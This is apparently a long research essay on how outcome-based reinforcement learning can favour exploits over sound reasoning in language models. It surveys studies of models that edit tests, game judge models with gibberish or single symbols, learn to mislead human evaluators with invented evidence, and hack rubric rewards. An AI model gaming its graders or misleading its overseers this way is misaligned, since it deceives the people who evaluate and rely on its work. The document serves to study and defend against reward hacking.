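*Sufficiency* measures whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to follow. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

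Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles. The reward depended only on the answer. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In one extreme case, Llama 3.2-3B learned to answer futoshiki puzzles, a relative of sudoku, with only "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, a placeholder it had copied from its instructions.

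The obvious explanation is that the models didn't need to reason on these tasks. To test this, the team trained the same model again with instructions to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version trained to reason was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the direct-answer version. On tasks where at least one measure stayed high, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points. So outcome training kept the reasoning informative on tasks where it helped to earn reward, but the reasoning often became less informative on tasks where it didn't help.

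The results were better on difficult mathematics. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. On the 40 puzzle tasks, too, both measures improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

Yu and colleagues tried two fixes. The first was to fine-tune the model, before outcome training, on worked reasoning from a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers left out. They tested this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy had levelled off at around 30% without the examples, but reached 50% or more with the larger sets of examples.

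The other fix was to add one of the two measures to the reward. Raising either measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by restating the question in its reasoning. The team therefore also scored the reasoning with any paraphrase of the question removed, and the improvement remained.

But neither measure checks whether the reasoning is correct. The model that mistook a square for a triangle wrote reasoning that a reader can follow all the way to 4.5. Another model, trained with the sufficiency reward, had to find the fewest swaps that would make the string 11111000000 alternate between 0 and 1. Three swaps are enough. The model calculated that each of two target patterns needed ten, and gave the minimum as −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". The added reward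 still goes to reasoning like this whenever the second model can follow it, even if the answer is wrong. The reward is useful because it makes the written method easier to inspect, whether or not the method is sound.

### Does pretraining fill the gap?

One objection is that this matters little in practice, because pretraining also helps determine the method. Pretraining data includes many textbooks and programs, most of which solve problems properly. If the model is much more likely to use sensible methods than other methods before reinforcement learning begins, it should still mostly use them afterwards.

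The theory gives this some support. If 99% of a starting model's passing responses are honest, so are 99% of the filtered model's responses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) includes a theorem that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning under certain assumptions, but it also acknowledges that untrained models often reach correct answers through bad reasoning.

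But even on this objection, the reward leaves the method open, and the starting model determines it. The same reward can then lead to different methods in different models, or in one model on different tasks. Yu and colleagues found signs of this. Across their tasks, the rank correlation between initial and final scores was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency, and tasks that started low on these measures rarely improved. These are moderate correlations across tasks for a single model, so they could partly reflect differences between the tasks. Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence because it changed the starting model and kept the tasks and the reward the same. Fine-tuning on a few dozen worked examples was enough to change what the model then learned from the outcome reward.

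*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) changed the pretraining itself, training small models from scratch on known mixtures of data that included two collections of worked solutions, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1. Each collection has a recognisable format, so the researchers could see which one a model was using. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

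Almost every time, the model settled on one format and dropped the others. Usually this was the format that had given the most accurate answers at the start. One model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and switched to TinyGSM within one pass through the training questions. The researchers then pretrained a new model with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data. It started with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM solutions were again the more accurate ones, but training settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and accuracy dropped.

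Model size also affected the final method. When the researchers pretrained a model with 150 million parameters and one with a billion on the same data, the smaller one ended up writing short programs and the larger one explaining its solutions in English. The two models started with nearly the same proportions of each format and were trained on the same questions with the same reward, so a developer can't predict the final method from the starting proportions alone. Because none of these formats is a cheat, the experiment doesn't show how often pretraining would let an exploit become the main method.

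## When reward favours one method over another

An outcome reward favours neither of two methods that pass equally often, so underdetermination allows exploits without making them more common. An exploit gains on an honest method only if the two also differ in some way that affects training, most directly in how often they pass.

### The gap in success rates

Xumeng Wen and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia and several universities worked out the effect of such a gap in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, published in June 2025. They divide a model's responses to a question into those with correct reasoning, which has to be both logically accurate and complete, and those with incorrect reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that incorrect reasoning does, and *p*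 the current share of responses with correct reasoning. The average reward is then

μ = *p*α + (1 − *p*)β

With σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected GRPO advantages in a large group are

correct reasoning: (1 − *p*)(α − β) / σ

incorrect reasoning: −*p*(α − β) / σ

Because every reward is 0 or 1, σ is √(μ(1 − μ)). If α is greater than β, correct reasoning has a positive expected advantage and incorrect reasoning has a negative one, so training makes correct reasoning more common. If α and β are equal, both expected advantages are zero.

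The proof assumes that α is greater than β, which Wen and colleagues expect because pretraining on huge amounts of text gives models a good grasp of logic. It also assumes that the group is large enough for its average and standard deviation to be reliable, and that its responses don't all get the same reward. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption can fail. A bias left over from pretraining may happen to produce right answers, and training would then reinforce the bias.

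The algebra does not depend on what "correct" means. Wen and colleagues replace correct and incorrect reasoning with long and short reasoning to explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. If long reasoning succeeds more often, training makes it more common.

The formulas work just as well for endorsed and unendorsed methods, although the original paper does not extend the theorem this way. With this extension, the paper's reason for expecting α to exceed β no longer applies. Correct reasoning tends to produce right answers because that is what makes it correct, but people can disapprove of a method that works perfectly.

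### Two worked cases

Take two programming tasks. On the first, 40% of the policy's attempts use an unendorsed method, such as guessing a formula from the examples. Those attempts pass 30% of the time, while honest attempts pass 90% of the time. On the second, only 1% of attempts use a lookup table, but they pass 90% of the time, while honest attempts pass only 10% of the time.

| | First task | Second task |
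|---|---|---|
| Endorsed method's pass rate (α) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unendorsed method's pass rate (β) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Share of attempts that are unendorsed (1 − *p*) | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Average reward (μ) | 0.66 | 0.108 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.474 | 0.310 |
| Expected advantage, endorsed | +0.51 | −0.03 |
| Expected advantage, unendorsed | −0.76 | +2.55 |

On the first task, the outcome reward discourages guessing even though nobody looks at how the policy solved the problem. An outcome reward can discourage a bad method in this way whenever that method is less reliable than the good one.

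On the second task, the reward strongly favours the lookup table, but only when the policy tries it. A group of eight attempts includes at least one lookup table 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% of the time, so the policy rarely receives the large advantage. The theorem's second assumption also fails here, because eight attempts give very little information about a method that appears once in a hundred attempts.

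In the other 92.3% of groups, every attempt is honest, and training reinforces the ones that pass. The honest method may therefore improve a lot before the lookup table becomes common. If the honest method's pass rate rises from 10% to 85%, most of the gap between the two disappears. So the outcome depends partly on how quickly the honest method improves compared with how quickly the lookup table spreads. Researchers have measured when real exploits begin to spread.

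### Do sound methods actually gain?

Wen and colleagues tested their prediction on DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model that other researchers had trained with outcome rewards, and on its base model. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both the right answer and correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each solution several times, and the team checked some of its judgments by hand.

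On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the answers. On two easier sets of problems, the base model could already find correct solutions within a few attempts, and training made less difference. Training made no difference on Minerva, which includes many physics problems unlike the training questions.

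The team then repeated the DAPO training to see when the improvement began. The proportion of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the first few steps and kept rising. But at step 180, when the model answered nearly all of the easier training questions correctly, a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

The theorem helps explain the remaining flaws, although Wen and colleagues expected β to fall during training. If nearly every answer is right and many responses have flawed reasoning, the flawed reasoning must lead to the right answer nearly every time. β is then close to α, and training puts almost no pressure against bad reasoning. Yu and colleagues saw something similar in their puzzle experiments, where written reasoning tended to stay informative only on tasks where it improved accuracy.

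### New methods or new proportions

Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that outcome training mostly changes how often a model uses methods it already has. They compared base models with their outcome-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

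The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, for example, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models were better at finding solutions that the base models could already produce, but could solve a narrower range of problems.

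Wen and colleagues object that pass@k counts right answers reached by bad reasoning. This problem is serious when k is large. On an AIME question, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time.

But lucky answers can't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest school word problems the models could solve, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. On similarly hard AIME problems, the base model had a sound solution to 5 of the 6 that the researchers could classify. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming benchmarks, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

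Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found evidence for both sides. They pretrained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the first attempt but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve in 128 attempts. On longer problems, it increased that number by up to 42%, provided that the training problems were just beyond the pretraining range, where the base model still succeeded occasionally.

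The evidence from larger models is also mixed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others as training continued. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to Yue and colleagues' view, at least for arithmetic. It found that outcome training changed which outputs the model produced but did not reshape its internal representations of reasoning errors.

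The two views are also less opposed than they sound, because a model that only gets more reliable at steps it already knows can start to solve problems it almost never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning correctly falls exponentially with its length. If every step is right 80% of the time, a 20-step solution succeeds 1.2% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time.

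Training can make a rare exploit common just by reweighting the methods a base model already uses. If the model produces a lookup table once in 256 attempts, training could make that its usual method. If training can also combine old steps into new methods, an exploit that never appears before training may still appear later.

A method can nevertheless be too rare for training to pick up. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms makes no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues varied how often a second type of word problem appeared in pretraining. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to this type when it made up 0.1% of the data or less, but at 1% the skills carried over even to the hardest problems.

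*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a similar threshold with models that had to decide whether to switch to a better option. When 1 in 23 decisions in the pretraining text was a switch, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch, and training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When switches were much rarer, training strengthened the models' existing preference and left them worse off than before. These switch rates describe the pretraining data, not how often the policy tries the method, so they don't give a safe rate for exploits.

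### When two methods tie

With only two methods and equal pass rates, the theorem favours neither. But a policy that sometimes fails has a third option, which makes the tie unstable. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulates a policy that chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward. The average update to each action is proportional to its advantage multiplied by its probability.

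Suppose the policy uses an algorithm 30% of the time and a lookup table 10% of the time. Both methods always pass, and the policy fails the other 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.4, so both methods have an advantage of 0.6 before any division by σ. But the update to each method is also proportional to how often the policy uses it, which gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the algorithm and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the lookup table. Geodesic proves that in this model the ratio of the algorithm's use to the lookup table's keeps growing.

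So a tie in reward favours whichever method is more common at the start, which will often be the honest one. Chance also affects which method training favours. When Geodesic started the two methods at equal probability, some simulated runs ended up mostly using one and some mostly using the other, depending on which the policy happened to sample early. Larger groups and smaller updates reduced this variation.

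These simulations leave out GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model, which in Dymetman's analysis can preserve the original proportions. They also treat each method as a separate action, whereas a language model's methods share parameters.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language model to respond as either of two characters, Alice and Bob. They then used reinforcement learning on one of two datasets with the same underlying questions. When they trained the model on Bob's dataset, the probability of responding as Bob approached 1 and accuracy on Alice's dataset fell to 0%. The researchers attribute this drop to the model selecting Bob, not to it losing the ability to answer. The experiment did not test what happens when two methods earn equal reward, because the researchers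 designed the characters so that only one did well on each dataset.

### What breaks a tie

Developers sometimes reduce the reward for long responses, which can favour one method over another even when both always pass. Suppose a pass earns 1, minus 0.01 per thousand tokens, and an algorithm takes 4,000 tokens while a lookup table takes 1,000. Their rewards are 0.96 and 0.99. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so the algorithm has an advantage of −1 and the lookup table has an advantage of +1. They would have the same advantages if every lookup table passed and every algorithm failed.

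The tiny penalty has this effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If some attempts fail, the standard deviation is much larger and the difference in length hardly matters. A length penalty therefore most affects the choice of method on tasks the policy already solves reliably. But the penalty doesn't always favour exploits. A lookup table for hundreds of test cases may be longer than the algorithm, and an exploit may require a lot of reasoning about how the grader works.

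Methods can also differ in how easily the policy gets better at them. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a mathematical model of selection among habits, calls this *learnability*. In its model, a method that starts with a lower success rate can still become dominant if its success rate rises quickly enough. Each method also improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it, which gives methods that are common at the start another advantage.

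Learnability could favour either method. A lookup table works almost immediately, so reward may favour it early in training. But it then has little room to improve, while an honest method that starts at 10% has a lot.

These effects clarify Anthropic's 2023 premise that a learner settles on a low-effort strategy. An outcome reward doesn't measure effort unless the developer adds a penalty for it. Without that penalty, training favours an easier method only if its ease makes it more reliable, quicker to learn or more common to begin with.

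Easier methods are often more reliable because they have fewer steps that can go wrong. If each step works 95% of the time, a three-step exploit passes 86% of the time, compared with 36% for a 20-step honest solution.

### Habits that help on every task

A lookup table is useful only where the policy can see the expected outputs, but some habits help on many kinds of task. *Physics of RL* considers *reward-seeking*, the habit of reasoning about how to get a high reward and acting on the conclusions. A policy that works out what the grader checks could score better in programming, mathematics and writing. Each success makes the habit more common on that task and, if it transfers, on others.

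The post compares reward-seeking with *local skills*, which work in one training environment and may not transfer to others. The expected reward in an environment is

*q* × (success rate with reward-seeking) + (1 − *q*) × (success rate with local skills)

where *q* is the probability that the policy reasons about reward. In simulations, reward-seeking could take over even from a very low starting probability if the policy trained in enough different environments. The lower the starting probability, the more environments it needed, and the relationship was roughly a straight line when both were on logarithmic scales. The author concludes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

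This result depends on reward-seeking having a higher average success rate than local skills and transferring at least as well. The author warns against taking the details too seriously, since the model makes several unrealistic assumptions, including that practising local skills does not improve the success rate of reward-seeking. One reader of the post suspected that task-specific habits might be easier to learn, because they make the best strategy for that task more obvious. Another noted that arithmetic also generalises well, though it has nothing to do with reward-seeking.

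Diverse training favours habits that are useful across many tasks, and only some of these are unendorsed. Checking one's own work and reading the question carefully help on almost every task, so diverse training should strengthen them too.

Some experimental evidence suggests that habits spread between tasks. In one of the runs in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, the model never tried switching in one type of situation, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Across the experiment, how often a model tried switching at a given decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Improvement depended instead on whether switching increased sharply in the run as a whole. A developer who removes an exploit from one environment may therefore find that the policy has learned it from another. That would not establish whether the policy has also acquired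 a motive, such as wanting reward.

### How fast an exploit spreads

The pressure towards an exploit depends on the gap in success rates, the share of attempts that already use it and the length of training. Geodesic's update rule can put rough numbers on this. Let *x* be the exploit's share, and suppose that the only alternative is an honest method. The logarithm of the exploit's odds against the honest method then grows at a rate proportional to

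2*x*(1 − *x*)(β − α)

In the second worked case, where the pass rates are fixed at 10% and 90%, the exploit's log-odds grow about 25 times more slowly when it makes up 1% of attempts than when it makes up half. Going from 1% to 2% takes almost half of the training time needed to go from 1% to 50%. If the exploit starts at 0.1% instead, reaching 50% takes about nine times as long. Halving the gap between the two pass rates doubles the training time.

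These figures come from a very simple model in which neither method gets better with practice. But they suggest that an exploit can be rare for most of a training run and still dominate by the end, so a low rate early in the run is weak evidence that the reward doesn't favour it.

Geodesic simulated a case with a smaller gap. The exploit always passed, while the honest method passed 80% of the time because the policy wasn't capable enough to solve the other 20% of tasks. When the two methods started out equally common, the policy learned the exploit. When the exploit started out rare, the policy first learned the honest method and switched to the exploit only after further training. With small groups and large updates, some starting points that had looked safe occasionally led to the exploit because the policy happened to sample it early.

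With enough training, the policy in this model always ends up using the method with the highest reward, so rarity only delays an exploit with a higher pass rate. Geodesic stresses that its toy models don't prove that large language models behave the same way. A developer could change the result by fixing the grader or by training the policy to solve the remaining 20% of tasks honestly, which would close the gap in pass rates.

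## What checking the result can and cannot rule out

Whether an exploit passes more often than honest work depends largely on the grader. Developers call a task verifiable when a program can grade the result, but the word covers checks as different as a proof checker and a multiple-choice answer key. Four properties determine how much room a check leaves for exploits:

- its *false-positive rate*, meaning how often it accepts a response it should reject
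- whether its errors are random or follow a pattern
- whether the model can alter the check or what the check reads
- how soon anyone learns the true result

Seven common checks compare roughly like this:

| Check | Wrong work it accepts | Kind of error | Can the model alter it? | When the true result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Almost none, for the theorem as written | Systematic, if someone wrote the theorem down wrongly | Not if it runs separately | At once |
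| Hidden tests | Programs that fail only on untested inputs | Systematic | Not if the developer locks them | At once |
| Tests the model can edit | Anything, after an edit | Systematic | Yes | At once |
| Multiple-choice key | No wrong choices, but it pays for lucky ones | Random for guessing, systematic for elimination | No | At once |
| Judging model | Varies widely | Mostly systematic | Only by what it writes to the judge | Depends on the task |
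| Human rater | A lot, when short of time | Both | Only by persuasion | Depends on the task |
| Result that takes years | Little, if people measure it well | Mostly luck | Possibly, by influencing events | Years later |

A formal proof checker comes closest to an ideal check because it accepts a proof only if every line follows from the axioms and earlier lines by fixed rules. Its main weakness is that someone can mistranslate the theorem into formal language, and a model can then earn full reward by proving the wrong statement. Hidden tests are weaker because a finite set of tests can't establish that a program works on every input (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*).

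Tests that the model can edit have no fixed false-positive rate. The rate might be 1% while the policy leaves the test files alone and 100% once it has learned to overwrite them, so a measurement taken before training is of little use. The model's ability to edit the tests is often the easiest property to fix. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, found that simple environment hardening cut reward hacking by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms) without lowering task success.

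Locking files doesn't prevent every way of manipulating a score. *AI Finds A Way*, which collects 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, includes an agent that learned to play the video game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. In some early runs, the agent used ordinary moves to steer the network that determined its score, so that the simulated monsters never fired.

### Random and systematic error

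Two graders with the same false-positive rate can have very different effects on the policy they train. Suppose each accepts 50 out of 1,000 wrong answers, but one accepts them at random and the other accepts them because they open with a certain phrase. With the random grader, every kind of wrong answer passes 5% of the time, so the policy can't find a kind that passes more often. With the other grader, a policy that always opens with the phrase passes every time without solving anything. That grader's false-positive rate could reach 100% by the end of training, even though the grader hasn't changed.

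Random errors still have a cost. If a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *b*, a method that is right a fraction *c* of the time has a pass rate of

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*c*

The gap between two methods' pass rates is therefore multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, but the more accurate method still passes more often as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. If both are 20%, the gap is 60% of its true size. In Geodesic's toy model, where halving the gap doubles the training time, training would take about 1.7 times as long.

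An error is random in this sense only if it occurs independently each time the grader checks an answer. A wrong entry in an answer key may be an accident, but it stays the same whenever the question comes up, so the policy can learn to give that wrong answer.

Plesner and colleagues tested random errors by training Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on short Python problems with three tests each. Each time a problem came up, they chose at random, with a set probability *p*, whether to invert every test result for the whole group of responses. An inversion reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is 1 − 2*p* times the true one. In the programming puzzle, an error rate of 20% would reduce a passing attempt's advantage from +2.08 to +1.25 on average.

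When trained without added errors, the model scored 0.890 on held-out problems, graded with the correct tests. Training with error rates of up to 20% changed this score by less than 1 percentage point. The score fell by 2.0 points at 30% and by much more at 40%. These estimates are uncertain, and the results at 20% are also compatible with a loss of 2.9 points.

Errors that affected only some responses in a group did more damage than errors shared by the whole group. At an error rate of 10%, the best scores were 0.854 and 0.864 with two versions of the uneven errors, compared with 0.891 and 0.893 when the whole group shared the error. That makes sense, because uneven errors can rank a bad response above a good one. But most versions had only two training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

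These experiments support the claim that random error mostly slows learning, but not the broader reading that the paper's title suggests. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time, so, as they acknowledge, the errors could not form persistent blind spots. They came closer to testing such blind spots when they replaced the tests with a judge, a model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, not far below the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked early at 0.704 and then got worse while the reward from the judge kept rising.

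Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the results the smaller judge accepted were less likely to be correct. It looks as if the policy was exploiting systematic errors. The experiment can't confirm this because it had only one run per judge and didn't include an analysis of what the policy had learned.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) examined what the policy had learned, starting with the rule-based graders that developers commonly use for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers these graders accepted were right, but they rejected about 14% of right answers, because a fixed rule may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". When the researchers had a small model recheck the rejected answers, the trained policy's average score over six benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%.

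They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better judge. On a fixed set of answers, it recognised 62% of the right answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. But it did worse when used in training. After about 450 steps, the policy's reward rose sharply while its correctness fell, as judged by GPT-4o, which the team used as a reference. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish.

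The team had measured the judge's accuracy on ordinary attempts at the problems, which don't include answers made up of a single bracket. That accuracy is a poor guide to how the judge will treat the outputs a policy produces during training. The judge was already easy to fool with lone symbols before fine-tuning, though the policy never exploited this.

A learned judge doesn't have to fail like this. Huang and colleagues also tested xVerify, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Across six kinds of attack, the 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of the fake answers, and during training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Size alone was less reliable protection. A 72-billion-parameter judge specialised in mathematics still accepted 12% of the fake answers on average. All these judges were also given the correct answer, which makes grading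 much easier than judging an essay.

### Multiple-choice answers

A multiple-choice key never accepts a wrong choice, but it pays for right choices however the model made them. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance that flawed reasoning ends in the right choice as

(1 − λ)*s* + λ/*n*

where *n* is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing, and *s* is the chance that the model prefers the right option for some other reason, such as having eliminated options that were obviously wrong.

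Suppose λ is 0.5 and *s* is 0.6. Flawed reasoning then earns a reward 55% of the time with two options and 35% of the time with ten. If *s* stays the same, adding options can't bring the rate below 30%, because extra options only make guessing, the random part of the error, less successful. To make elimination, the systematic part, succeed less often, the question writer has to make the wrong options more tempting.

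Guo and colleagues measured both effects by sampling responses and checking the reasoning behind them. Increasing the number of answer options from two to ten reduced the share of responses that earned a reward despite flawed reasoning from 24.1% to 9.5%. On a separate set of medical questions, they kept the number of options the same but replaced weak wrong options with ones the model tended to choose, and the share fell from 26.0% to 11.0%.

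The effect on what the models learned was less straightforward. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.6% on a ten-option test after training on ten-option questions and 52.4% after training on two-option ones. Part of this gap came from matching the format, since models generally did best when the training and test questions had the same number of options. The choice of wrong options also mattered a great deal. Qwen2-7B, trained on two-option questions, scored 47.0% when the wrong option was the one it was most likely to pick and 39.9% when it was the one it was least likely to pick. In the second case, the model soon answered most questions correctly every time and wrote shorter reasoning.

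A tempting option that is meant to be wrong can also turn out to be correct. For 222 of 5,000 medical questions, the process that generated new wrong options produced at least one that meant the same as the right answer, such as thiamine for vitamin B1. The researchers screened these out. Otherwise, a correct choice would have been marked wrong.

### Human raters and judging models

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers use somebody's judgement of the result. *AI Finds A Way* describes a 2017 example in which people watched clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one that came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

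Language models can do something similar with arguments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on an automatic imitation of human ratings. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

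Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators also got worse at spotting mistakes. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%, and the rate rose by 18.3 points on the programs. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

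The researchers did not design these rewards to encourage deception. In a pilot study, people typically wrote two or three simple tests for a program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The models learned to pass the checks a hurried person would make. The evaluators might have done better with more time or better tools. The models were also small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters.

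Later work has found the same gap between approval and quality when models do the judging. Much of this work concerns *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. A judging model decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge or a strong one, and compared the judge's decisions with those of three frontier models. On the model's medical answers before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of criteria. During training, the researchers looked only at criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. All three frontier models rejected 39% of the weak judge's new credits early on and 65% by the end. With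 the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both judges made the same three kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, inferred things that weren't in the response, or accepted a passage that was on the right topic but didn't contain the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

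Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse responses. When the frontier models used the rubric, they preferred the response from the policy trained on medical prompts with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and very little to things it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this imbalance doesn't prove the cause, and the frontier models may be biased too.

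Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem of unknown biases by planting known ones. They treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, systematic bias and random noise. They added a bonus to an ordinary judge's score for a feature such as particular words or self-praise, then trained a small model on the combined score. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, the rewarded feature was probably too rare for the model to find in time.

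In a medical setting with a bonus for self-praise, the model's score on a health benchmark fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 after, even though the judge was still scoring true quality throughout. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

Researchers have since proposed ways to limit the damage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies as the policy trains. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family also grades the policy, to measure how much the training judge overrates it. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. Neither method can add a criterion for a fault that nobody has thought of.

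### How far an exact check goes

Defenders of outcome rewards can take all this as support, because the failures above mostly involve judgement, and scoring steps usually requires more judgement than scoring a final answer. On this view, a developer with a trustworthy check of the result should rely on it rather than add a learned score that the policy can game.

Agrawal and colleagues give some evidence for this. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy they trained on a learned model's combined step scores got 31% of the GSM8K word problems right, compared with 71% when they trained it on correctness alone. With 7 billion parameters, the two methods performed almost equally well, so the harm isn't inevitable.

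An exact check of the result rules out false successes, but a model may still have reached a correct result through unsound reasoning or forbidden means. A proof checker is a partial exception because it checks every line of the proof, which is itself a chain of reasoning.

The more serious gap is that checking the result can miss forbidden methods, and *AI Finds A Way* has several examples in which the score was accurate. In one, researchers trained agents to command small armies in StarCraft II and rewarded them for winning. The reward rose as hoped. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had left the area where they had control. The game then handed their units to its built-in AI, which was fairly good at fighting. The agents did win, but they had learned almost nothing about combat.

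In another experiment, two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable walls, boxes and ramps. An early version of the world had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it. They really did stay hidden. After the researchers enclosed the area and penalised leaving it, hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at the right angle to force them out through the boundary walls, so that seekers couldn't use them. Seekers learned to stand on boxes and ride them to the hiders' shelter, using a quirk in how the simulation handled forces. A more accurate test of who was hidden would not have prevented any of these methods.

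A check that seems exact can also be wrong. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task rewards an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down. One agent reached a record 40% success rate by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate. Monsters then kept changing appearance at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success. Years of training earlier algorithms on the same game had not revealed this flaw.

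Defenders of outcome-based training can fairly answer that developers fixed several of these problems without scoring individual steps. The StarCraft researchers changed what happened at the edge of the map, and the hide-and-seek team added walls. Such fixes work when a developer notices the exploit and can tolerate it until it is fixed, as in a game. How much the method matters also depends on what the developer wants. Unsound reasoning matters little to someone who needs only correct answers to sums, but someone training an agent to use real computer systems may care a great deal about how it gets its results.

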